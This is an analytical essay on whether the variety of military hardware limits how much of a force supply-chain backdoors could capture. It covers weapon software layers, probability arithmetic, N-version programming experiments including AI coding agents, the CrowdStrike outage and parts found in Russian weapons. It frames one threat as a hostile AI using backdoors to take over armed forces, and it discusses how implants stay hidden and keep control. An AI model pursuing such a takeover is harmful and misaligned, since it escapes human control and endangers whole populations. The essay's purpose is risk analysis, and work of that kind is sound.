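# Does the variety of military hardware limit what supply-chain backdoors could capture?

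## The argument from variety, and what capturing a force would require

A supply-chain backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone puts into a product before or during delivery, or through a later update. Armed forces have reason to worry about backdoors because they buy from thousands of suppliers and computers run nearly every function of a modern weapon. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found cases in critical American weapons that may have been failed attempts to plant something, according to CyberScoop's *DOD scientists say microchips in weapons can be hacked*. The board could not tell how common such attempts were.

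Foreign states are usually the ones suspected of planting backdoors, to read an enemy's messages or switch off its radars. People who study the risks of AI consider a larger threat, in which a hostile AI, or a small group using one, might take over a country's existing forces through their software instead of raising an army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists hacking military robots already in service as one route to a coup. How much of a force anyone could capture this way depends a good deal on how much its weapons have in common.

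The argument from variety is that a real arsenal is too mixed for an attacker to capture all of it through backdoors. Each platform, meaning one type of weapon or vehicle with its own design, has its own contractors, generation of chips and software, often in several versions. An attacker who wants the whole force has to get a backdoor into one platform after another, and each attempt can fail or be discovered. The attacker ends up with scattered pieces, such as some trucks, a radar and a missile whose launcher its crew still controls, which are not enough to seize a country. The idea that variety protects is well regarded in computer security, where such variety is called heterogeneity. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021), a comparison of computer defences with biological ones, credits the unplanned mix of hardware, operating systems and software packages with some protection from widespread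 attacks, particularly for users of uncommon systems, and a strategic bomber is a very uncommon system.

But the same work notes that economic and technical pressures favour standardisation, which is where the opposing argument begins. Weapons that look nothing alike may contain the same chips, run the same operating system, receive signals from the same satellites and take updates from the same company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. A part, program or service on which several platforms depend is a shared component. It is a chokepoint if compromising it would reach a large part of a force. The result would be a common-mode failure, in which several systems go wrong at once from one cause. Critics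 of operating-system monopolies made this case more than twenty years ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sums up their point as "one flaw, all instances" and extends it to software that a single family of AI models writes, defends and tests.

If variety protects, taking over a force gets harder with every platform in it, and defenders get that protection as a by-product of messy procurement. A would-be usurper would then do better to build new weapons or win over generals. If chokepoints matter more, buying another type of aircraft adds very little safety, which depends instead on how well somebody guards a short list of parts and services. The technical detail roughly suggests that both views can be right, about different kinds of attack.

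### The layers of a weapon

For this purpose, a missile or a fighter can be treated as a weapon controlled by layers of hardware and software. The chips are the bottom layer. Firmware, the software stored inside a device, starts each chip and controls the hardware around it. An operating system divides the computer's time and memory among the applications that run on top of it, which do military tasks such as steering a missile or tracking a target. Data links connect these layers to the rest of the weapon and to the outside world. A maintenance and update service keeps the system working for decades.

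The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) lists custom circuits, programmable logic, microprocessors and flash memories among the obvious targets in US Air Force weapons. Of these, only custom circuits are inherently specific to a platform. Manufacturers sell the same processors and memories to any buyer. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, are common in weapons made in small numbers. They fall in between, because the blank chip is a standard product but its configuration is specific to the system that uses it, such as a radar. The Academies also warn that supposedly noncritical parts can give attackers a way in, which means more parts for attackers to target and for inspectors to check.

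In the 2021 essay *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the researcher Tarah Wheeler wrote that many military systems contain the same foreign chips and code as commercial ones, much as everyone in the world uses the same phones and network equipment. They excepted sensitive systems that use domestically made chips under a Pentagon programme called Trusted Foundry. The essay is not based on an inventory, so it supports the claim that many systems share these parts but doesn't show how many do, or which weapons contain which parts.

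How widely firmware is shared depends on who wrote it. The maker of a memory device ships the same firmware to all its customers, while the contractor that builds a flight computer writes start-up code for that computer alone. Operating systems are more uniform. Flight controls and similar equipment run a real-time operating system, which is a small operating system for embedded computers that must respond within deadlines. Contractors commonly license one from a vendor instead of writing their own.

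Applications are the layer most specific to each machine. Code that flies one aircraft depends on that aircraft's control surfaces, sensors and weapons, and would be useless in another. But programmers build much of this code from shared components. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes how camera images in a surveillance or targeting drone may pass first through OpenCV, a free computer vision library, and then through machine-learning frameworks that rest on hundreds of further packages written by people around the world. The article also describes a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool present in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor spent three years gaining authority over the project before inserting it. Automated security tools missed the backdoor, and a human investigator caught it in 2024 after noticing that a computer was under a suspiciously heavy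 load. Trained AI models may become shared components too. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) observed that there is often only one "best" model for any set of data, and that a force that relies on it everywhere has a predictable single point of failure.

Data links have to be common to some extent so that weapons can exchange data. Nearly all major weapons and avionics systems depend on one decades-old standard for internal wiring and messages, the 1553 data bus, according to Synack's *This vulnerability puts the future of U.S. warfighting at risk*, published on a site that a security company runs. A weakness in the standard itself may be exploitable everywhere, but a doctored chip from one maker of 1553 equipment reaches only that maker's customers. Similarly, every American military satellite navigation receiver uses the same GPS satellites, but DOT&E's *FY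 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, names four main contractors for the newest receivers.

Maintenance and updates may be the most concentrated layer, because one company's engineers and servers can support every copy of a product it has sold. Weapons also need this support for a long time. CyberScoop reports that the Defense Science Board believes malicious insertions can happen at any stage of a weapon's life, including routine repair, and that a well-made one cannot be detected until it activates, when it may look like a design flaw.

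Different weapons therefore share the most near the bottom of the stack and in the links and services outside the weapon, and the least in the applications, which contain the instructions for steering, aiming and firing.

### Interception, denial and command

A backdoor can have three effects: interception (reading the data a system handles), denial (stopping the system from working) and command (making it do what the attacker wants). These loosely correspond to the three properties that security engineers try to protect, which are the confidentiality of data, the availability of a service and the integrity of both. An attacker needs to know much more about the particular platform for some of these effects than for others.

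An attacker can intercept traffic by controlling the radio or cipher device it passes through, provided there is some way to get the data out. It hardly matters whether the radio is in a tank or a frigate. An attack that only disables equipment can be even cruder. In some of the tests that GAO reviewed, merely scanning a weapon's computers shut down parts of it, and the testers had to stop one trial for safety reasons. An attacker who halts a processor will disable a missile or a truck without needing to understand either, though redundant computers and manual controls may reduce the effect.

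Command is harder than denial because a weapon's processor has no general-purpose "obey" function. Someone who controls the chip or operating system of a guided missile still has to find out which numbers in memory represent the target, how the guidance software checks them against other sensors, which safety interlocks could block the attack and what the crew will see on their screens. The attacker then has to get the changes right, preferably after rehearsing on a copy of the real equipment. All of this is adaptation work, the engineering needed to turn access to a shared component into a particular effect on a particular platform. A mistake in it usually breaks the weapon, so the attacker achieves denial instead of command.

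Breaking into a system and controlling it take separate work, as a civilian case that GAO cites shows. In 2015 researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component, shutting off its engine and working its brakes. To do anything useful from that component, they first had to study that model's software and the internal network that links its control units.

Schneier and Wheeler likewise thought that, in war, guns whose targeting systems switch off and stay off were more likely than guns that turn on their owners, and self-driving trucks that roll into a ditch more likely than trucks that run down friendly soldiers. They did not rule out attackers taking command of weapons, and mentioned hijacked drones and a missile retargeted in mid-air as possibilities. They also recalled Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, when a suspected cyber attack left Syrian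 radar screens showing no threat as the bombers flew over. This case falls between denial and command. If the story is right, the attackers made the radars display something false, which takes more knowledge than breaking them, but the military result was still to deny Syria the use of its radar.

The chokepoint side's strongest argument is that an attacker could command weapons through the interface their operators use, which already turns simple orders into correct behaviour. An attacker who controls the operator's console, or the headquarters system that sends it instructions, can rely on the weapon's own software to carry out orders. One test team in GAO's report did something close to this. It took over the operators' terminals, saw in real time what the operators saw, and could manipulate the system.

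That was one of many findings in the 2018 report, which drew on the Pentagon's tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions. A two-person team got into one weapon in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One programme had fixed only one of the twenty flaws that an earlier assessment had found in its system.

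The report is weaker evidence about supply-chain backdoors than those anecdotes suggest. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts, GAO says its examples are "unique to each weapon system", and nobody tried to take control of twenty weapons at once. Officials in some programmes complained that testers had more information about the design than an enemy would. The testers and National Security Agency officials answered that an enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks. This dispute matters for variety because, if control of a weapon depends on inside knowledge of its design, an attacker must steal or reconstruct that knowledge for each platform. The auditors' table of threats is consistent with this, since it lists only top-tier attackers as ones who may develop detailed technical knowledge of a target to do more damage.

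On the other hand, quite different weapons had the same sorts of faults, such as weak passwords, unencrypted internal messages and alarms that nobody read. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes systemic weaknesses, which lie in one thing that many systems depend on, from systematic weaknesses, which people keep repeating because they work in the same way, even in products with no part in common. The faults in GAO's examples were largely systematic. Variety of parts gives little protection against such faults, although an attacker still has to exploit them one system at a time.

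In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems able to survive attack, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years, and blamed the failures mainly on cyber weaknesses. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. The office still lists networks and subsystems that its testers were not allowed to test, and it recommends cyber assessments of the "software factories" and supply chains behind the weapons. More scrutiny seems unlikely, because GAO later found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

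### From one weapon to a force

Capturing a force means commanding enough of it at the same time to use it or to stop the rest from resisting. Capture therefore depends on coverage, which is the share of a force that one compromise reaches, as well as on timing and how long the command lasts. Command of one type of fighter would be a catastrophe for its owner but would fall well short of capture.

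The coverage a usurper needs is not fixed. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A usurper might therefore command a modest part of a force and deny the use of the rest. This is a serious problem for the argument from variety in its simple form, because denial requires so little knowledge of each platform. However, it helps the attacker less than it might seem if they must command particular units, such as those near the capital, and the backdoors happen to be elsewhere.

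An attacker working through a military supply chain would find it hard to compromise a whole force at once. Some weapons are switched off in hangars, and others are at sea. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that full testing could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to certain places. A malicious update would spread just as slowly. For months only part of the force would carry it, and any early misbehaviour would alert the rest of the force. A backdoor in a chip arrives with the weapon, but factories deliver weapons over many years.

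Capturing a force also requires directing it. Lohn explains that hidden software inside a defended network is hard to direct because too much traffic to and from it alerts the defenders. An implant that makes its own decisions needs less traffic, but the computers it has infected may be too small to run a capable AI. A simple trigger set in advance avoids this problem but is less flexible. It may be enough to shut equipment down on a given day, but it is poorly suited to fighting a battle.

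Finally, an attacker would need to stay hidden before using the backdoor and keep control afterwards. Staying hidden looks feasible, since one test team in GAO's sample worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and slow patching gives an implant a long life. Keeping control is harder, because crews can cut the power, reload the software or disable the hardware by hand. There is some evidence that crews would struggle to regain control from the keyboard. In one test the operators spotted the intruders and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round it. In another the operators needed outside help to restore the system. Those operators were defending a computer, though, and a crew that knows its missile battery has been taken over can also cut the power or disable it by hand. These options would be lost if the weapons had no crews.

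### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how these considerations oppose each other. Suppose a force has twenty equally important platforms and an attacker needs command of at least ten.

In the first case, each platform needs its own backdoor, and each backdoor has a 30% chance of success. On average the attacker captures six of the twenty platforms, or 30%. The chance of capturing ten or more is about 4.8%, which is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k) for k from 10 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k platforms out of twenty.

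Now suppose that twelve of the twenty share one component, which the attacker has a 30% chance of compromising, and that the other eight are safe. If compromising that component automatically gives the attacker command of all twelve, the chance of reaching ten is 30%, about six times what it was before, even though expected coverage has fallen to 18%.

The attacker's chances fall if the attack must also be adapted to each platform. Suppose that, after compromising the shared component, the attacker has a 50% chance of adapting the attack to each of the twelve platforms, and at least ten adaptations must succeed. The probability of that is 79 in 4,096, or 1.9%. Multiplying by the 30% chance of compromising the component gives about 0.6%. If each adaptation has a 90% chance of success, the result is about 27%.

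| Case | Expected coverage | Chance of at least 5 of 20 | Chance of at least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate backdoors, 30% each | 30% | 76% | 4.8% |
| Twelve platforms share a component, no adaptation needed | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| The same, adaptation succeeds 90% of the time | 16% | 30% | 27% |
| The same, adaptation succeeds 50% of the time | 9% | 24% | 0.6% |

With these numbers, a shared component beats twenty separate attacks only if adaptation succeeds at least about two-thirds of the time. So it matters a great deal whether the attacker wants denial, for which adaptation is often trivial, or command. The column for five platforms weakens the case for variety. If a quarter of the force is enough, a varied force is riskier to own, because an attacker with twenty separate chances will very likely capture five platforms.

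The percentages are invented, and several of the assumptions favor either the attacker or the defender. The example weights all platforms equally, although a ballistic-missile submarine matters far more than a supply truck. Treating the other eight platforms as safe has a large effect on the result. If the attacker had a separate 30% chance at each of them, the 0.6% in the last row would rise to about 9%. The example also uses the same 30% for a component that everyone depends on and for an obscure part of one vehicle, although attackers would spend more on the first and defenders ought to guard it better. It assumes that all successes happen at the same time and last. Leaving out the risk of discovery overstates the chances of an attacker with twenty operations to hide. If each operation had a 5% risk of exposure, the chance that at least one was discovered would be 64%, and that discovery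 might prompt a search for the others.

The 4.8% holds only if success against one platform does not change the chance of success against the next, and the same goes for the twelve adaptations. If one piece of know-how decides all twelve, the 50% case gives 15% instead of 0.6%. A single skilled team, a common habit among weapons programmers or an AI system that is good at this kind of engineering could each link the outcomes like this. Computer scientists have long used the rule of thumb that a diverse network is safer than a uniform one, but *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) says that nobody had given this belief a quantitative scientific basis.

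## Experiments on whether separately made systems fail separately

The 4.8% in the example of twenty platforms depends on people who build things separately making unrelated mistakes. Software engineers have long cared whether this is true, because N-version programming relies on it. In this method, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, the majority will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

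### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read radar data, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of radar echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier study had used the same problem, so the researchers had already cleared up ambiguities in the specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and counted a failure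 whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since those that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The student with the most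 experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with the others.

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives a version in which the chance that two parties both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and that each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each of the rest. Each program then fails once in a thousand inputs. If the failures were unrelated, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in ten thousand. The covariance can also be negative if teams have to use different methods and what is hard for one method is easy for another. Their programs can then, in principle, fail together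 less often than if their failures were unrelated. This is probably the most favourable theoretical result for the argument from variety, but an arsenal doesn't get designs that differ in this way merely by having many contractors.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom process. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cites a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the critics' own and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The reply also reports that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a majority vote of three on about 40, a seventeenfold improvement. The published failure rates imply that a majority vote of three independent programs would have failed on about one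 input in a million.

A military that relied on varied equipment for protection would struggle to measure that protection by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately made programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

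### The same task, given to AI agents

Cost was the other objection to N-version programming, and AI has mostly removed it. *Jas* (2026), an account of AI-assisted engineering, argues that one developer can now produce versions in many languages, but concedes that these versions share assumptions from the AI's training data.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode, which together ran 23 language models: two of Cursor's Composer models, five Claude models up to Opus 4.6, five OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4, five Gemini models up to 3.1 Pro, four Qwen models and two Gemma models. Each model tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200-case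 screening. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 passing programs on the same million random inputs.

| | 1986, students | 2026, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
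| Mean failures per million, single program | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 130.99 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', and they failed together only 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, compared with ten times in 1986. But the lower ratio understates how strongly the failures were correlated, because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the joint failures expected by chance. The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected if their failures were independent.

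Changing the programming language or the agent system made little difference to how often two programs failed on the same inputs. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%).

Most of the problems came from two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that covers them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is far larger than the second. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which changed the answer only in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.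 That seems to blame the specification a little too much, since the circle mistake looks like an ordinary geometry error, and Knight and Leveson thought their own specification did not cause the shared faults they found. Under either explanation, the faults occurred where the task was hard or unclear, regardless of who wrote the program.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, far fewer than the worst single program, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the programs. A shared fault could explain why the improvement was only threefold. If about 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault affecting 419 inputs, any group containing two of them would fail on those inputs, which alone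 would produce almost exactly the observed average. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million also has only about an 8% chance of appearing in a 200-case screening.

None of Codex's programs failed after passing the screening. A buyer who used only Codex would therefore have done better than one who spread the work over all five systems, but could not have known this from the screening. The experiment covered a single small task, with one attempt per combination of model and language, so the ranking of suppliers may not hold elsewhere.

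### The monoculture debate

Attackers, unlike random inputs, look for weaknesses. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the best-known case that uniformity helps them. They focused on Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the next computer was very likely to be running the same software. Spare copies protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that can reach all of them, so they concluded that protection required different kinds of computer. A trade association critical of Microsoft published the report, which didn't help its reception, although Geer told InternetNews, in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that an all-Linux world would be just as bad.

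Geer and colleagues' second category of dangerous target was the unique and indispensable system, such as a military computer or an airport's flight control. They thought society could protect these systems by concentrating money and skilled people on them. A chokepoint in an arsenal falls into both categories. It may have a single supplier, which a government can guard closely, but a failure there reaches many weapons at once.

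The replies were mostly practical. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, argued in a research note that InternetNews quoted that diverse systems have holes too. Linux or open-source products figured in 16 of the 29 advisories from CERT, a computer emergency response team, and a company that ran several systems would have to deal with the holes in all of them. Dave Aucsmith, debating Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), observed that airlines standardise their aircraft to reduce procurement, operation and maintenance costs, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

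Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He noted that the Storm worm infected between one million and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, patches and settings. He added that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that having two varieties instead of one adds little diversity compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato South American farmers grow. A mixed network may even be easier to break into, since an attacker can choose the weakest component.

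That last objection depends on what the attacker wants. More kinds of component give someone who needs only one way into a network more to try, but a usurper who needs to control half an army has to compromise many kinds, not just the weakest.

### When variety helps in a simulated network

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* quantifies some of these arguments by simulating an organisation with 2,003 computers, in which an attacker breaks into some machines and then moves from one to another. Every application, library and operating system can exist in one version or in several, and each version has a set probability of containing a vulnerability. The attacker has working exploits for some of the vulnerabilities. The simulation counts how many applications and operating systems are compromised.

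Variety does not reduce the final damage if the attacker can exploit every vulnerability and the additional versions are as flawed as the original, although the attacker needs more exploits. If the additional versions are more flawed, variety can increase the damage. A varied network in which each version had a 20% chance of being vulnerable suffered 1.5 times the damage of a uniform one with a 10% chance. This makes Gartenberg's and Schneier's worries about cost more serious, because a defender who pays for ten versions may have less to spend on the quality of each.

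Variety helps when the attacker runs out of exploits. In one set of runs, the attacker had two exploits for each kind of software, and a fifth of the versions were vulnerable. With up to ten versions, on average no more than two were vulnerable, so the attacker could exploit them all and variety made no significant difference. Damage began to fall beyond ten versions, most quickly between twenty and sixty. Shared vulnerabilities reduce the benefit, because one exploit then works against several versions. As the attacker got stronger, damage rose gradually in the varied network, whereas a single additional exploit could cause a sudden jump in the uniform one.

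In the paper's most favourable comparison, varying all three layers of software cut the share of compromised applications by 39%. Part of that gain came from better programs, because the varied software was also assumed to be half as likely to be vulnerable. The simulated network is also an office network, with browsers and email, in which an attacker who compromises an operating system automatically compromises every application on it. That assumption leaves out the work of adapting an attack to take command of a missile.

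### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to Falcon, intrusion-detection software used by many organisations, and the update crashed their Windows computers. No attacker was involved. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows.

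Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies often put part of their software in the kernel, the most trusted level of the operating system, so that it can see everything and intruders can't easily switch it off. A failure there is hard to contain, whereas an ordinary application would have failed by itself and restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike published the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, so 78 minutes were enough to do the damage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows computers running the software were back online by 29 July.

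Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. Counting machines would therefore have badly understated how much depended on CrowdStrike's software. The same is probably true of weapons, since a part found in one percent of a force's vehicles could be in all of its command posts.

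Variety did protect some people. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* states that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working. The US military also seems to have avoided disruption. A Defense Health Agency spokesperson told DefenseScoop, in *DOD 'monitoring' networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*, that the agency did not use the affected software, and the US Transportation Command reported no problems. Breaking Defense's *Joint Chiefs Chairman says DoD operations not affected by widespread CrowdStrike 'glitch'* (2024) reports that General CQ Brown, then the top American officer, said operations appeared unaffected but expected adversaries to study the episode. These statements date from the day of the outage and were not based on an investigation.

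In the terms used for backdoors, the outage was denial. The same faulty file crashed hospital and airline computers without being adapted to either. The outage also depended on customers receiving the update within minutes, and many deployed weapons can't receive updates that quickly.

### Accidental and planted faults

All these faults were ordinary programming mistakes, including the ones that the simulated attacker exploited. Such mistakes cluster where a task is difficult, whoever does the work, whereas a planted backdoor goes wherever its supplier's products go. In the 2026 experiment, the circle mistake appeared in programs from several companies, but a backdoor that one company had planted in its own agent's output would have stayed in that company's programs. Variety therefore probably protects better against a single corrupt supplier of finished products than the experiments suggest.

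Separate development protects much less if the corrupt supplier sits further down the chain. All eighteen Californian students in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment had to use the same Pascal compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A backdoor in that compiler could have reached all eighteen programs, however independently the students had worked. Tests like Knight and Leveson's would be unlikely to reveal it, because an attacker can choose a trigger that a million random inputs would never contain.

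An attacker who plants flaws doesn't have to wait for a supplier to make a mistake. If five suppliers have equal shares of a market and the attacker corrupts two, the backdoors cover 40% of it. If twenty suppliers have equal shares, corrupting two covers 10%. So the number of separate suppliers matters from the second one onwards, as long as they don't buy from each other or from the same source.

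Running several versions inside one weapon has mixed results. If an attacker corrupts one version out of three, the other two outvote it. But Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which used two programs and disconnected the system when the two disagreed by too much. Backup procedures allow the A310 to land safely after a disconnection, but in a weapon with the same arrangement, an attacker who controlled one program could switch the system off, though not steer it.

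The experiments on accidental faults become relevant again when an attacker has entered twelve platforms through a shared chip and must adapt the attack to each. If the platforms' software contains the same mistakes in the same difficult places, as it well might if one AI designed all twelve, an attack developed for the first platform may need few changes for the other eleven.

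## The parts found inside Russian weapons, and what is known of American ones

A backdoor in a chip can reach only the platforms that contain that chip. Armed forces rarely publish parts lists, so outsiders usually can't check which platforms do. Russia is the exception. Thousands of its missiles and drones have come down in Ukraine since February 2022, and several groups have opened the wreckage and published what they found. Most of these groups wanted to tighten sanctions, so they paid more attention to foreign parts than to Russian ones. Their inventories are still the best public evidence of which parts the platforms in one arsenal share.

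### How inspectors identify a part

Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, describes how one team of field investigators photographs weapons where it finds them and records the markings on their components, which can show the brand, model and date of manufacture. The investigators then ask each part's manufacturer who bought it and trace it from one distributor to the next. They sent manufacturers more than 1,500 of these requests between February 2022 and April 2025, and they have recorded well over 12,000 components.

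The brand on a chip doesn't prove where it came from. Many chip companies only design their products and leave the manufacturing to factories in other countries. Some of the parts found in Russian weapons were counterfeits, as the companies whose names they carried confirmed. A chip may therefore come from a factory that the company named on it has never controlled, so the name doesn't guarantee that nobody has tampered with the chip.

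The investigators see only some of the wreckage, and its condition varies a lot. If an inventory doesn't list a part for a missile, that is weak evidence that the missile lacks it. Finding the same part in two weapons is much stronger evidence that they share it.

### What the inventories count

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published one of the early inventories, *Silicon Lifeline*, in 2022. Byrne, Somerville and colleagues inspected 27 systems that Russia had fired at Ukraine or lost there, including cruise missiles, communications systems and electronic warfare equipment, and found at least 450 different foreign-made parts. US companies appeared to have made 317 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*. Two American firms, Analog Devices and Texas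 Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western parts, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western*.

The field investigators whose work Hayes describes belong to Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces diverted weapons. Their early findings are in *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022), which counted more than 650 foreign component models from 144 manufacturers and concluded that Russia was highly reliant on a narrow set of technology. A larger count from the following year shows how this can be true with so many manufacturers.

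Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Sanctions to Stop Western Technology from Helping Russia's Military Industrial Complex*, analysed 1,057 foreign parts from 58 pieces of equipment and identified 155 manufacturers. Analog Devices made 186 of the parts, Texas Instruments 145, Microchip Technology 96, Intel 63, AMD 62 and Infineon 60. Those six companies account for 58% of the total, while 81 of the 155 manufacturers have only one part each in the table. An attacker who could corrupt any product of the six largest makers could therefore compromise more than half of the parts in this sample, whereas one with access to a randomly chosen supplier could probably compromise only a single relay or connector.

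Ukraine's military intelligence service runs the largest inventory, an online database. In June 2025, War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor`s weapon* listed 4,876 foreign parts in 170 weapons. TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026) put the count at 5,816 parts in 202 weapons in early August 2026. By 13 November 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 parts in 214 weapons.

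These totals are weak evidence of how many parts the weapons share, so they support neither side of the argument about variety. They work out at 28.7 parts per weapon in June 2025, 28.8 in August 2026 and 29.8 in November. If the database counted each model of part once, and the weapons had many models in common, each new weapon should add fewer parts than the one before, and the ratio should fall. It has risen slightly instead. Either the weapons share little or, more likely, the database counts a part again each time it turns up. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* mentions that some of the database's entries for one drone duplicate each other, which points to the second explanation.

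The database's list of manufacturers is more useful because it shows who owns some of them. Burr-Brown belongs to Texas Instruments, and Dallas Semiconductor belongs to Maxim Integrated, which belongs to Analog Devices. So fewer independent companies are behind Russian weapons than the names on the chips suggest. A merger doesn't make two companies' existing chips alike, but it may put the companies under the same management, on the same computer network and eventually in the same factories.

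### How far the largest makers reach

The published tables can't be used to work out how many of the 58 pieces of equipment contain at least one Analog Devices part, because Bilousova and colleagues break the parts down by manufacturer and by class of equipment, but not by both together. Analog Devices' 186 parts average about three per piece of equipment, but they could be concentrated in a few pieces. The breakdown by type of part does show which kinds of chip turn up everywhere.

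| Foreign parts found | Armoured vehicles and artillery | Drones | Electronic warfare | Helicopters | Missiles | Small devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 11 | 46 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 39 |
| Memory devices | 4 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| FPGAs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| All types | 119 | 247 | 58 | 127 | 238 | 268 |

Only 23 of the 1,057 parts are FPGAs, but they appear in all six classes. They are also among the most important parts, because the configuration loaded into an FPGA can determine how a radar or navigation receiver processes its signals.

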